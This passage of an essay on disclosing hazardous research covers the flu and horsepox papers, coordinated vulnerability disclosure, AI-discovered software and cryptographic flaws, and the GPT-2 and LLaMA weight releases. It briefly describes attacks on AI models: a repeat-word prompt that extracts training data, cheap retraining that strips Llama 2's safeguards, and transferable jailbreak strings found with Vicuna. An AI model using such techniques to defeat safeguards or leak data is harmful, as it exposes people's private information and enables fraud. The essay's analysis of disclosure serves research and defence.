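In 2011 two laboratories, Ron Fouchier's in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passed more easily between mammals. Supporters said the results would help health officials spot dangerous strains in nature, while critics feared an attack or an accident. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, reviewed both papers. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that all 23 members voted that December to ask the journals to cut key details and give them only to researchers who needed them. The journals agreed, although *Science* wanted a written government plan for sharing the withheld details. Thirty-nine flu researchers also began a 60-day pause on such experiments that ultimately lasted a year, according to *The Evolution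 of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

The plan for sharing the details never materialised. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that no good international mechanism existed for passing them on and that no agency would take on the job. The agreement to cut the papers also brought American and Dutch export controls into effect, because the normal exemption for basic research applies only if the researchers share it freely, according to CIDRAP's *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*.

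In March 2012 the board considered revised versions and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some changes. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought Fouchier's paper would not enable misuse in the near term, while the minority thought it would do so immediately and directly. All of them had read the same manuscript and questioned the same authors, so sharing information had not removed the disagreement. The Dutch government granted Fouchier an export permit in April, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May.

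The board could only advise, and a journal that disagreed was free to publish. In 2005 the American health department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to print a study of how terrorists might poison the milk supply, and the journal printed it anyway.

The horsepox case shows how much can depend on one publisher's review. In 2016 David Evans's team at the University of Alberta built the horsepox virus from manufactured DNA, funded by a drug company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox doesn't make people ill, but critics feared that publishing the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox. American rules on dangerous research didn't apply, because horsepox wasn't on their list and the money was private. Two leading journals rejected the paper. According to *How do we control dangerous biological research?* (Lentzos, 2018), a committee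 at a third publisher, PLOS, judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, and *PLOS One* published it in January 2018. The earlier rejections may have had nothing to do with safety. Still, an author who can keep submitting a paper until somebody accepts it will end up with the most favourable judge.

Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether synthesizing horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse. In the passage Lentzos quotes, Lewis imagines 100 well-meaning scientists, each deciding alone whether to make the virus.

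Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, say that they told the World Health Organization about their plans, commissioned a legal review, and had four Canadian federal agencies evaluate the paper. But checking that work is legal and safely run doesn't reveal whether other virologists had considered doing it and decided against it. That evidence would have corrected for the curse.

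Experts still disagree about how much harm the paper could do. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (Inglesby, 2018) argues that the benefits didn't justify the risks. *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus* (DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall) concludes that such work would remain difficult even after publication, which limits who could misuse it. If this is right, the judgment at PLOS may have been sound. The process was still poor, because a more dangerous paper would also have been published if one publisher's reviewers had misjudged it.

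### What AI groups keep to themselves

AI researchers face the same decision when they find a cheaper way to train powerful models, for example, or when a test shows which parts of building a weapon a model can help with. Some groups have written rules for making it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, announced in 2018 that it would keep its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Conjecture, a London start-up, published a policy in 2022 that sorts projects into public, private (shared with a limited group) and secret (known only to specific people).

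The large companies have also become more restrictive about publishing, for more than one reason. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Anthropic said that year that it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that its researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish.

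Under these rules, unlike Breit's, the reviewers usually work for the organisation that did the research, and their decisions bind nobody else, so another laboratory that finds the same training method can publish it. Editors also can't do what Breit's colleagues did, because AI researchers can post their papers online themselves.

### What secrecy costs

Keeping a dangerous finding secret can make it harder to find out that it is wrong, as happened after researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013. Existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise it, so the researchers, with the journal's agreement, kept its genetic sequence private until somebody had a treatment. This was responsible given what they believed, but Lewis and colleagues explain that it also limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually tested the organism, they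 found that existing antitoxins did work.

People who don't know about a result will also spend time and money finding it again. This makes the curse worse, because each rediscovery adds another person who could publish without knowing that someone has already decided against it.

Companies can also pass off commercial secrecy as caution. Outsiders can't easily tell the difference, since publishing a training method might help both reckless developers and competitors. They can check whether the company will show the withheld material to independent experts with no product to sell. They can also check whether it holds back dangerous findings that would improve its reputation, because a company that stays silent only when silence is profitable gives little evidence of caution.

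### From full publication to silence

Between publishing everything and saying nothing, an author can delay, publish in part, or share the finding with named people.

Full publication makes sense when a finding adds little to what is already public, or when the people who need it are too many or too scattered to contact. It can also prevent accidents by warning other researchers. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that an altered mouse virus had killed vaccinated mice. Their government favoured publication largely because another group might otherwise make something similar without realising the danger.

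Delaying publication is useful if something will change in the meantime, for example if a defence will be ready. A fixed delay with no such purpose, like a six-month embargo on a training method, mostly protects a commercial lead. Someone also has to decide when the delay ends. APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to publish the wartime papers that *Physical Review* had held back.

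Partial publication works when the public needs the conclusion and only someone planning misuse needs the method. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, suggests that the horsepox team could have reported how well the vaccine worked without saying where the virus came from. Partial publication doesn't help if the conclusion itself is the hazard. The flu papers also show that authors should decide who will receive the sensitive details before promising to cut them.

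Sharing with named people is best when a few identifiable people can use the finding to protect everyone else, such as those who can repair a hole in encryption software or DNA screening. The list has to be short. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the finding, there is an 18% chance that at least one of ten will do so, and a 45% chance with thirty.

Withholding is right when the harm could be enormous, defenders could do little with the finding, and few others are likely to reach it soon. The carbon measurement met these conditions fairly well. Someone who chooses to withhold should do it quietly.

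How soon others will find the same thing affects all these choices. Suppose misusers would need two months to exploit a finding, defenders would need six months to prepare, and another group will publish it in three months.

| What you do today | Misuse possible from | Defence ready | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | month 2 | month 6 | 4 months |
| Withhold | month 5 | month 9 | 4 months |
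| Tell the defenders privately | month 5 | month 6 | 1 month |

Withholding the result only delays the exposure, while telling the defenders shortens it. If the other group took four months or longer, telling the defenders would eliminate the exposure. Withholding does better if nobody else finds the result for years, and better still if nobody ever does.

The decision also depends on who might misuse the finding. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the threat comes from a few sophisticated groups, an author can widely share a hazard that is easy to discover, because those groups probably know about it already. If the threat comes from many unskilled people, publishing even an easily discovered hazard is risky, because most of them would never have discovered it themselves.

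Authors tend to believe that others are close behind, which is convenient for anyone who wants to publish. Joliot-Curie's group thought that scientists everywhere were hard at work on the neutron question, when only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. Even when the belief is true, it is a weak argument for publishing. If somebody else will release the same result next month, publishing today does little extra harm but also little extra good, apart from the credit to the author.

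When colleagues disagree, the more restrictive choice has the advantage that they can relax it later. Their options also narrow as the work goes on, which is why the NSABB and Esvelt both want reviews to start before the experiments do. Esvelt consulted experts from several fields before publishing his method for spreading altered genes through wild populations, and they agreed that it would be hard to misuse. Fouchier had already described his flu results at a conference in Malta months before the NSABB voted on whether they should be published.

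## Telling those who can fix a hazard first

People who find security flaws in software have spent decades working out who should hear about a hazard first. Most of them now practise coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish it once it is fixed or a deadline passes.

### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers that a doctored image file lets an attacker take over any phone that opens it. She writes to the phone's maker, whom security people call the vendor. Her report includes the file, instructions for reproducing the problem, and the date she will publish. The vendor acknowledges and checks the report, then writes a fix and sends it out as an update. Researchers usually wait a few more weeks before publishing the technical details, because attackers could use them against people who haven't installed the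 update. Once she publishes, other experts can check the fix, and makers of similar software can look for the same mistake.

If a vendor doesn't answer, the researcher can turn to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and try to reach the vendor themselves, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes the vulnerability after 45 days whether or not a fix exists, though it will negotiate the date.

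Google's Project Zero team looks for flaws in Google's own products and those of other companies. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to fix a flaw, and the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix comes out. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes them then. Anthropic's AI models now find thousands of flaws, and its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter deadlines for any the company reports from January 2027.

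| Who reports the flaw | Normal deadline | Extra time | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Negotiable | May publish earlier |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | Up to 14 days, if a fix is nearly ready | 7 days |
| Anthropic, from 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 14 days, if the vendor is making progress | 7 days |

An international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, sets out how vendors should receive reports and publish warnings, but leaves the length of the deadline open. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. They must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix. While the law was under negotiation, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter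 that it would give many government agencies a running list of unfixed flaws, which spies and criminals would try to steal.

### What the deadline is for

A vendor has reasons to delay. Fixing a flaw takes engineers away from other work, admitting to it is embarrassing, and users bear most of the harm if attackers find it first. If the researcher promised to keep quiet until the vendor was ready, the vendor could veto publication indefinitely by ignoring her. If she sets a deadline instead, she publishes when it passes, even if the vendor never responds.

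The deadline restrains the researcher too, who might feel sure after a week that the vendor is stalling and that the public ought to know. Without a shared rule, the least patient person to find the flaw would decide for everyone. The rule doesn't remove the curse completely, because a finder who allows 45 days will publish before one who allows 90. But the finders differ by a few weeks, and the vendor gets some warning in every case.

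A deadline works only if vendors believe it will be enforced. Every report from Google Project Zero (2019) therefore includes a notice that, without a fix, it "will become public at the deadline". Publishing an unfixed flaw can hurt people, so a researcher who considered only the current case would often want to wait a little longer. If she did, vendors would soon learn to count on extensions.

CERT/CC adopted its 45-day rule in October 2000 and announced it on a mailing list for security specialists (CERT/CC, 2000). Some of them thought 45 days was far too long. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, complained in Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", but conceded that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both sides, since others blamed it for releasing any details.

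Limited evidence suggests that deadlines speed up fixes. Around January 2020 Google reported that vendors were fixing 97.7% of Project Zero's reports within 90 days, according to Security Magazine. Nobody knows what the figure would have been without a deadline, and vendors may hurry for Google but ignore a student. In a better test, Ashish Arora and colleagues compared in 2010 how fast vendors fixed flaws before and after the flaws became public. At any given moment, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix once the flaw was public. This measures the effect of publication, not the threat of publication that a deadline creates, but vendors who respond so strongly to publication presumably also want to release a fix before it happens.

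Releasing a fix doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. A flaw in a component may need one fix from the company that wrote it and another from each company that built it into a product. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial to give those other companies more notice. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team announces the vendor, the product and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis 2025). Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change. The notice helps defenders plan, but it is also a small information hazard, because attackers learn from it which product is worth examining.

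### The embargo on Spectre and Meltdown

The more people who need to prepare a fix, the harder it is to keep the flaw secret until they are ready. In June 2017 Project Zero told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws that became known as Spectre and Meltdown. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and starting them early, and the flaws let a program exploit this guessing to read data it should not have been able to access. Almost every computer and phone had at least one of the flaws. Chipmakers, operating-system developers and large cloud companies agreed to keep them secret until 9 January 2018, more than seven months after the first report.

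The details came out six days before that date, although nobody seems to have leaked anything on purpose. Linux, a widely used operating system, is developed in public, so its developers had to post their fix where anyone could read it. Outsiders noticed them rushing through a large change that would slow computers down, with little explanation. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's chips didn't need the change, and gave a technical reason that pointed towards the flaw. On 2 January *The Register*, a technology news site, reported that Intel's processors had a serious design flaw, and the researchers published everything the next day.

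The companies inside the embargo had most of their fixes ready. Many smaller cloud providers and operating-system projects had heard nothing and had to start from scratch. Intel later told members of Congress that it hadn't informed the government's computer emergency team before the news broke. Telling more organizations in advance would have left fewer people unprepared but made an earlier leak more likely.

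Three teams discovered Meltdown independently, and any of them could have published it alone, but all of them reported it privately. The embargo ended early, but the secret had lasted about 97% of its intended time, so the teams' restraint supports coordinated disclosure more than the early end counts against it.

### When AI finds flaws in bulk

Coordinated disclosure developed when flaws were hard to find, so a vendor might receive a few serious reports a month. In 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that is very good at finding flaws. It also used this and other models to look for flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596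 flaws to 281 projects. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 to 680 projects, an average of about 21 more a day.

The table gives the totals that Anthropic (2026) published for the year to 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
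| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one reported flaw in eight. Many reports were recent, but the 1,596 from before 22 May had all passed the 90-day deadline by 20 August. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws in those early reports, more than 960 of those flaws would still have had no known fix in November. Some of these were probably false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, and maintainers may have fixed others without saying so or decided that they didn't matter. Still, it is hard to blame the rest on reluctance, because a deadline can push an unwilling company to act but doesn't give a volunteer more time to work on fixes.

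Anthropic's new policy cuts the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 or 45, which puts more pressure on maintainers, but it also promises not to send a project large numbers of reports without first trying to agree on a pace the maintainers can sustain. The shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are using similar tools. If attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding a given flaw on their own, they will find it within 90 days 14% of the time. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, that figure rises to 49%, but they will find it within 30 days only 20% of the time. A shorter deadline helps only if the fix is ready before it expires, because publishing an unfixed flaw reveals it to every attacker at once.

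Pacing reports moves part of the delay to a stage that no deadline covers. The deadline runs from when Anthropic sends a report, so a flaw can stay secret for as long as it waits in the queue. Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they haven't yet had the capacity to report. It publishes a ledger with a coded fingerprint of each finding and the date it recorded the finding, including for flaws it hasn't reported yet. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the details come out, anyone can check that they match and see how long the flaw waited.

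At first, Project Glasswing's partners had to keep their findings inside the programme, so a company outside it could be running the same faulty software without knowing. In May, Anthropic let partners share findings at their own discretion with regulators, maintainers, the press and the public, provided they followed responsible-disclosure standards, according to Quartz (2026). The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* welcomed the wider pool of defenders. But the change also lets the partner most eager to publish decide for all of them. The standards keep this tolerable because they require even that partner to tell the vendor first.

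### Flaws in AI models

Researchers have already reported some flaws in AI models this way. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word for ever could make it reproduce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later. They warned that OpenAI could block that request without fixing the underlying weakness, which was that the model had memorised the text.

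In ordinary software, an engineer can usually find the faulty line and rewrite it. When a cleverly worded request gets past a language model's safeguards, developers can't find a line to fix, so they retrain the model or add filters, and a slightly different version of the request often still works. The same trick may also work on other companies' models. A researcher who tells only one developer may leave the others exposed, but telling all of them means trusting a dozen competitors with the trick.

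In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. They wanted a standard form for reports, so that a developer could quickly see what had gone wrong and how to reproduce it. They asked developers to run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith. They also called for a shared channel to send reports to every developer whose models might have the same flaw.

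The promise matters because reporting a flaw in an AI model is often a volunteer's dilemma. The researcher who reports it may have broken the developer's terms of use to find it, and could lose access to the model she studies. Removing that risk makes each researcher more likely to report. But a shared channel gathers working attacks in one place, so whoever runs it would need better security than most of the people reporting to it.

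Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that AI researchers shouldn't simply borrow the norms of software security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because a good fix usually exists and vendors can send it to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe thought neither could be taken for granted with AI research. Suppose a paper shows how to imitate anyone's voice from a few seconds of recording. Telling the telephone companies first might help a little, but the imitation would fool people because they trust familiar voices, and that habit can't be changed in the 90 days that software vendors are often given to fix a flaw.

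Their warning is about hazards that lack a fix, but some AI hazards have one. In 2023 a team led by Microsoft researchers found that AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite the genetic sequences for dangerous ones. Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for such sequences, but their software missed many of the rewritten versions. The team privately told the companies and government officials about the problem and helped improve the software, which then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. *Science* published the study in October 2025.

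This went well because a small number of companies used the screening software and could update it quickly. The team also decided before publication who would receive the sensitive details, which the bird flu researchers of 2011 had not managed to do. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the details and decides who may see them. The protection is still partial, because the software misses some versions, the team tested it only on computers without making the proteins, and better software doesn't help if a company doesn't screen its orders.

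### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

The hardest test so far came in 2026 and involved a flaw in the underlying mathematics. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

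Anthropic had been more open a few months earlier. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, detailed attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk. The later findings concerned systems in use, and there was no single vendor to tell.

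Cryptographers have developed replacements, called post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics that doesn't share these weaknesses. But every bank, browser and government office has to switch to them, which takes years. Even after speeding up their plans, Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish only in the first half of 2027. Switching also can't protect encrypted messages that somebody has already recorded and may be able to decrypt later.

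On 2 December the government called for a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography. Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reported that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies joined the appeal. Like Project Zero's early notice, but on a much larger scale, the appeal told people to prepare without revealing the flaw. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Google and the software group Mozilla sped up their plans, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

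The vagueness led to inconsistent official accounts. The Rupture Brief (2026) pointed out that officials reported no immediate and widespread threat in one statement that day, while the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a notice. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. People who can't examine a finding have to rely on how officials describe it, so the officials need to agree on a description beforehand.

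Nobody has announced a date for publishing the weaknesses. That is defensible, since a 90-day deadline would expose everyone who hadn't finished a switch that takes years. But without a deadline, nothing protects against a veto on publication, and the agency advising on disclosure may gain from an unfixed weakness in other countries' codes, much as a vendor gains from silence. The NSA seems to have resisted that incentive in this case. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency issued its public warning sooner than even the companies expected. A promise to publish once a stated share of important systems had switched would keep some pressure on everyone without an arbitrary date.

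### Whether to stop looking

The government also asked the companies to stop looking for such weaknesses, which coordinated disclosure has never required. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all three had, and the joint statement mentions no pause. According to VandeHei, the companies believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

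Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people should trust a cipher only after experts have tried hard to break it, and she thinks nobody can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a few companies. She has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but security researchers with no such stake make similar arguments. Christopher Soghoian, an independent expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

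Both arguments depend on how soon others will find the same things. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses within a few months, so a third company with similar models could probably do so too. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months to the pause, and by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a long pause would use up most of defenders' lead. The fear of theft is a reason to pause, though, because a working attack that nobody has developed can't be stolen.

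It would help to separate research on the old algorithms from research on their replacements. Once everyone knows they must abandon an old algorithm, a better attack on it adds little to the defence and could be stolen. Finding an attack on a replacement now is much more useful, because it could stop the whole world from moving to a weak algorithm. Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the switch was still under way. A pause on all AI-powered cryptography research would stop the most useful work along with the most dangerous.

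The NSA is considering going further, by requiring security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. A first look resembles an ordinary private report, except that it goes to a government instead of a vendor. Clearances could discourage people from reporting at all. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. A researcher facing that risk would have good reason to tell someone else first, or to publish before anyone could stop her.

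## Releasing model weights

A developer that releases an AI model's weights openly can't change or withdraw anybody's copy, whereas a software vendor can send out a fix for a faulty product. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model with a fairly short program. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights, stored in a file about the size of a high-definition film.

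A company that keeps a model's weights on its own computers and offers access over the internet can watch for misuse, block a customer or tighten the safeguards. Once it releases the weights, it can do none of this, because people can run the model offline and retrain it as they like. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining the largest Llama 2 chat model, which Meta had released with safeguards. The retrained model refused only about 1% of harmful requests in their tests.

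One release is enough to make a model or one like it public, however many people hold back. The release can come from another developer that has trained a similar model, as happened with GPT-2, or from someone who has a copy of the original, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

### GPT-2 and the groups that could copy it

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the model could continue an invented news story for a page or more. On 14 February 2019, the company announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would release only a much smaller version. It worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model but hoped that fewer would do so at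 first, leaving time for discussion.

Part of the motive was symbolic. Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, based on interviews with many of the people involved, quotes a senior member of OpenAI who expected rapid progress. He thought that if the field didn't start changing its habits while caution still seemed laughable, it wouldn't be ready five years later, when caution would matter.

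OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, which gave it time to study the effects of each one.

| Date in 2019 | Size of the version OpenAI released | What other groups were doing |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Researchers argued over whether the danger was real |
| May | 355 million | Hugging Face and the makers of Grover, a similar model, held back their largest versions |
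| 20 August | 774 million | Two students at Brown University released a full-size copy two days later |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Salesforce had released a slightly larger model in September |

Outsiders predicted much of this. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that training such a model in a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected OpenAI's decision to withhold the model to delay others by at least a couple of months, which he welcomed. But he thought it would shut out small organisations, while a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay. Even Eric Zelikman, who defended OpenAI in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, expected a copy to appear online within a few months.

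Several groups held back. Hugging Face, then a start-up building chatbots, promised not to release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI was overrating the danger but showed moral deference by following its release schedule out of respect for its colleagues there. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet made a full-size version public.

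### A student who changed his mind

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish a full-size copy of GPT-2 on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He had never worked with this kind of model before. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that the project took about 200 hours and cost €600 to €800. Google had given him most of the computing power free through a programme for researchers, and he later told Shevlane that it was worth about $43,000.

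Leahy had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and the model's dangerous reputation made copying it more exciting. OpenAI's staff called him within a day or so. Jack Clark, who ran its policy team, told him more about how propagandists might use such a model. This weakened some of Leahy's arguments, but he still meant to publish.

Leahy changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Shlegeris didn't think releasing GPT-2 would do much direct harm, but he argued that researchers would one day build something truly dangerous, and that by then they would need to be in the habit of letting one another take time over a release. Leahy agreed at once, and didn't want to become known as the first person to break that norm.

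*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents Leahy's conduct as a way to avoid the unilateralist's curse. He had set a release date, published his reasons in advance, and read every reply. He wrote afterwards that he still stood by most of what he had said, so he too deferred in action more than in opinion. Many of those who replied, perhaps most, had wanted him to publish, so a vote among them might have favored release. But people who choose to comment on a blog post are a poor sample of those who could copy the model or those it might affect.

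Leahy gave up little by withholding his copy of GPT-2. In an *Addendum* to his posts, he reported that it was far worse than the original. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its error score was 109, compared with 8.6 for the original. He doubted that it wrote as well as the smallest version OpenAI had released. He still held it back, because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and because publishing it would undercut his own argument. One reader on LessWrong called the gesture purely symbolic. The episode shows that a respectful conversation can change a stranger's plans, but not how often that would work if the model were valuable. A year later Leahy helped to found EleutherAI, a group that trained and released open models in the style of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor.

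### Two students who published

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students in computer science at Brown, released the weights of their copy of OpenAI's GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy. They had copied it without any experience of language models, and concluded that many others could too. They also thought that defenders needed large models, because these were the best tools for detecting the text that such models generate.

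The students put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, close to Howard's guess. They had used about $500,000 worth, again free from Google, but Gokaslan told Shevlane that they had wasted most of it on variations and that the first of their ten attempts was the best. He thought a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. Google's team had a commercial reason to help, since copies of GPT-2 advertised its chips. The team asked the students to release their model quietly.

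Gokaslan and Cohen had written to some of GPT-2's creators with technical questions and got no answer. They never contacted OpenAI's policy team, so nobody there could make the case to them that others had made to Leahy. A policy of persuading copiers not to release their models has to reach all of them. If a dozen groups can copy a model and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all twelve do is 28%.

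Salesforce's researchers released their own model the next month. They had consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, but they didn't ask OpenAI either. Grover's developers then released their largest version, since similar models were already public. A member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the spread of such models contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the full GPT-2 in November.

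### What nine months of caution bought

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse but conceded that it couldn't know about every threat. Its partners had found reasons for some concern. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of ten, and the average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more comfortable releasing the full model. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the model's text, but judged it too unreliable to use alone.

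Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, because ill-intentioned people had to wait about four to seven months longer to download something like the full model. Since GPT-2 did so little harm, the delay probably prevented very little. The people most eager to release it were apparently right about its direct effects, and OpenAI was wrong about them. Clark defended the staged release at the time as practice, telling MIT Technology Review that researchers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work.

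Five years later, Clark was less sure. In *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), he suspects that withholding GPT-2 led more people to copy it, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Leahy's account gives this some support, though the companies that waited for OpenAI are evidence against it. Clark also estimates that the cost of training a model like GPT-2 had fallen from around $50,000 to around $250. Appeals to restraint cannot work for long when the price falls two-hundredfold in five years, because the number of people who must all agree keeps growing.

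### LLaMA and the people who had the file

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. In Meta's tests, the 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3, which was more than ten times as large, on most tasks. To help researchers who couldn't afford to train such models, Meta let academics and others apply for the weights. It considered each application separately, and its licence ruled out commercial use.

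On 3 March someone posted a download link for the weights on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Someone else suggested on Meta's code page that the company add the link to its instructions to save bandwidth. Meta had some copies taken down, but it kept approving applicants and defended its approach as balancing responsibility and openness.

Meta didn't announce how many people it had approved in that first week, though it later reported more than 100,000 requests over the first few months. If 1,000 people had the file and each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, a leak would have been likely.

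People began building on the leaked file immediately. By 10 March a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, had written software that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. Three days later researchers at Stanford introduced Alpaca, a version of the smallest model that they had spent less than $600 training to follow instructions. At the end of the month a team led from Berkeley released Vicuna, which cost about $300 to train. Both teams tried to respect Meta's licence by publishing only the differences between their weights and Meta's, which were useless without the original, but after the leak almost anyone could get the original.

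In June two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely. They gave the example of a note pretending to be from someone's son in need of money, which LLaMA wrote after ChatGPT refused. In July Meta moved further towards openness by releasing Llama 2 for anyone to download and nearly any company to use commercially.

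Nobody seems to have traced a serious crime or accident to the leaked weights. This is weak evidence that the leak was harmless, since developers have no record of what people do with a model offline, and fraudsters had other tools. But within five months people could legally download Llama 2, a better model, so the leak could only bring forward harm that Llama 2 would have made possible anyway.

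Models built on LLaMA also helped expose weaknesses in closed models. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used Vicuna's weights to find strings of characters that defeated its safeguards, and many of the same strings worked on ChatGPT and other companies' chatbots. They told the companies before publishing. Researchers with approved access to LLaMA could have done this without the leak, so the work is better evidence of what weights make possible for attackers and defenders than of what the leak itself caused.

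### Copying a model and breaking a promise

GPT-2 and LLaMA both became public against their developers' plans, but for reasons that call for different precautions.

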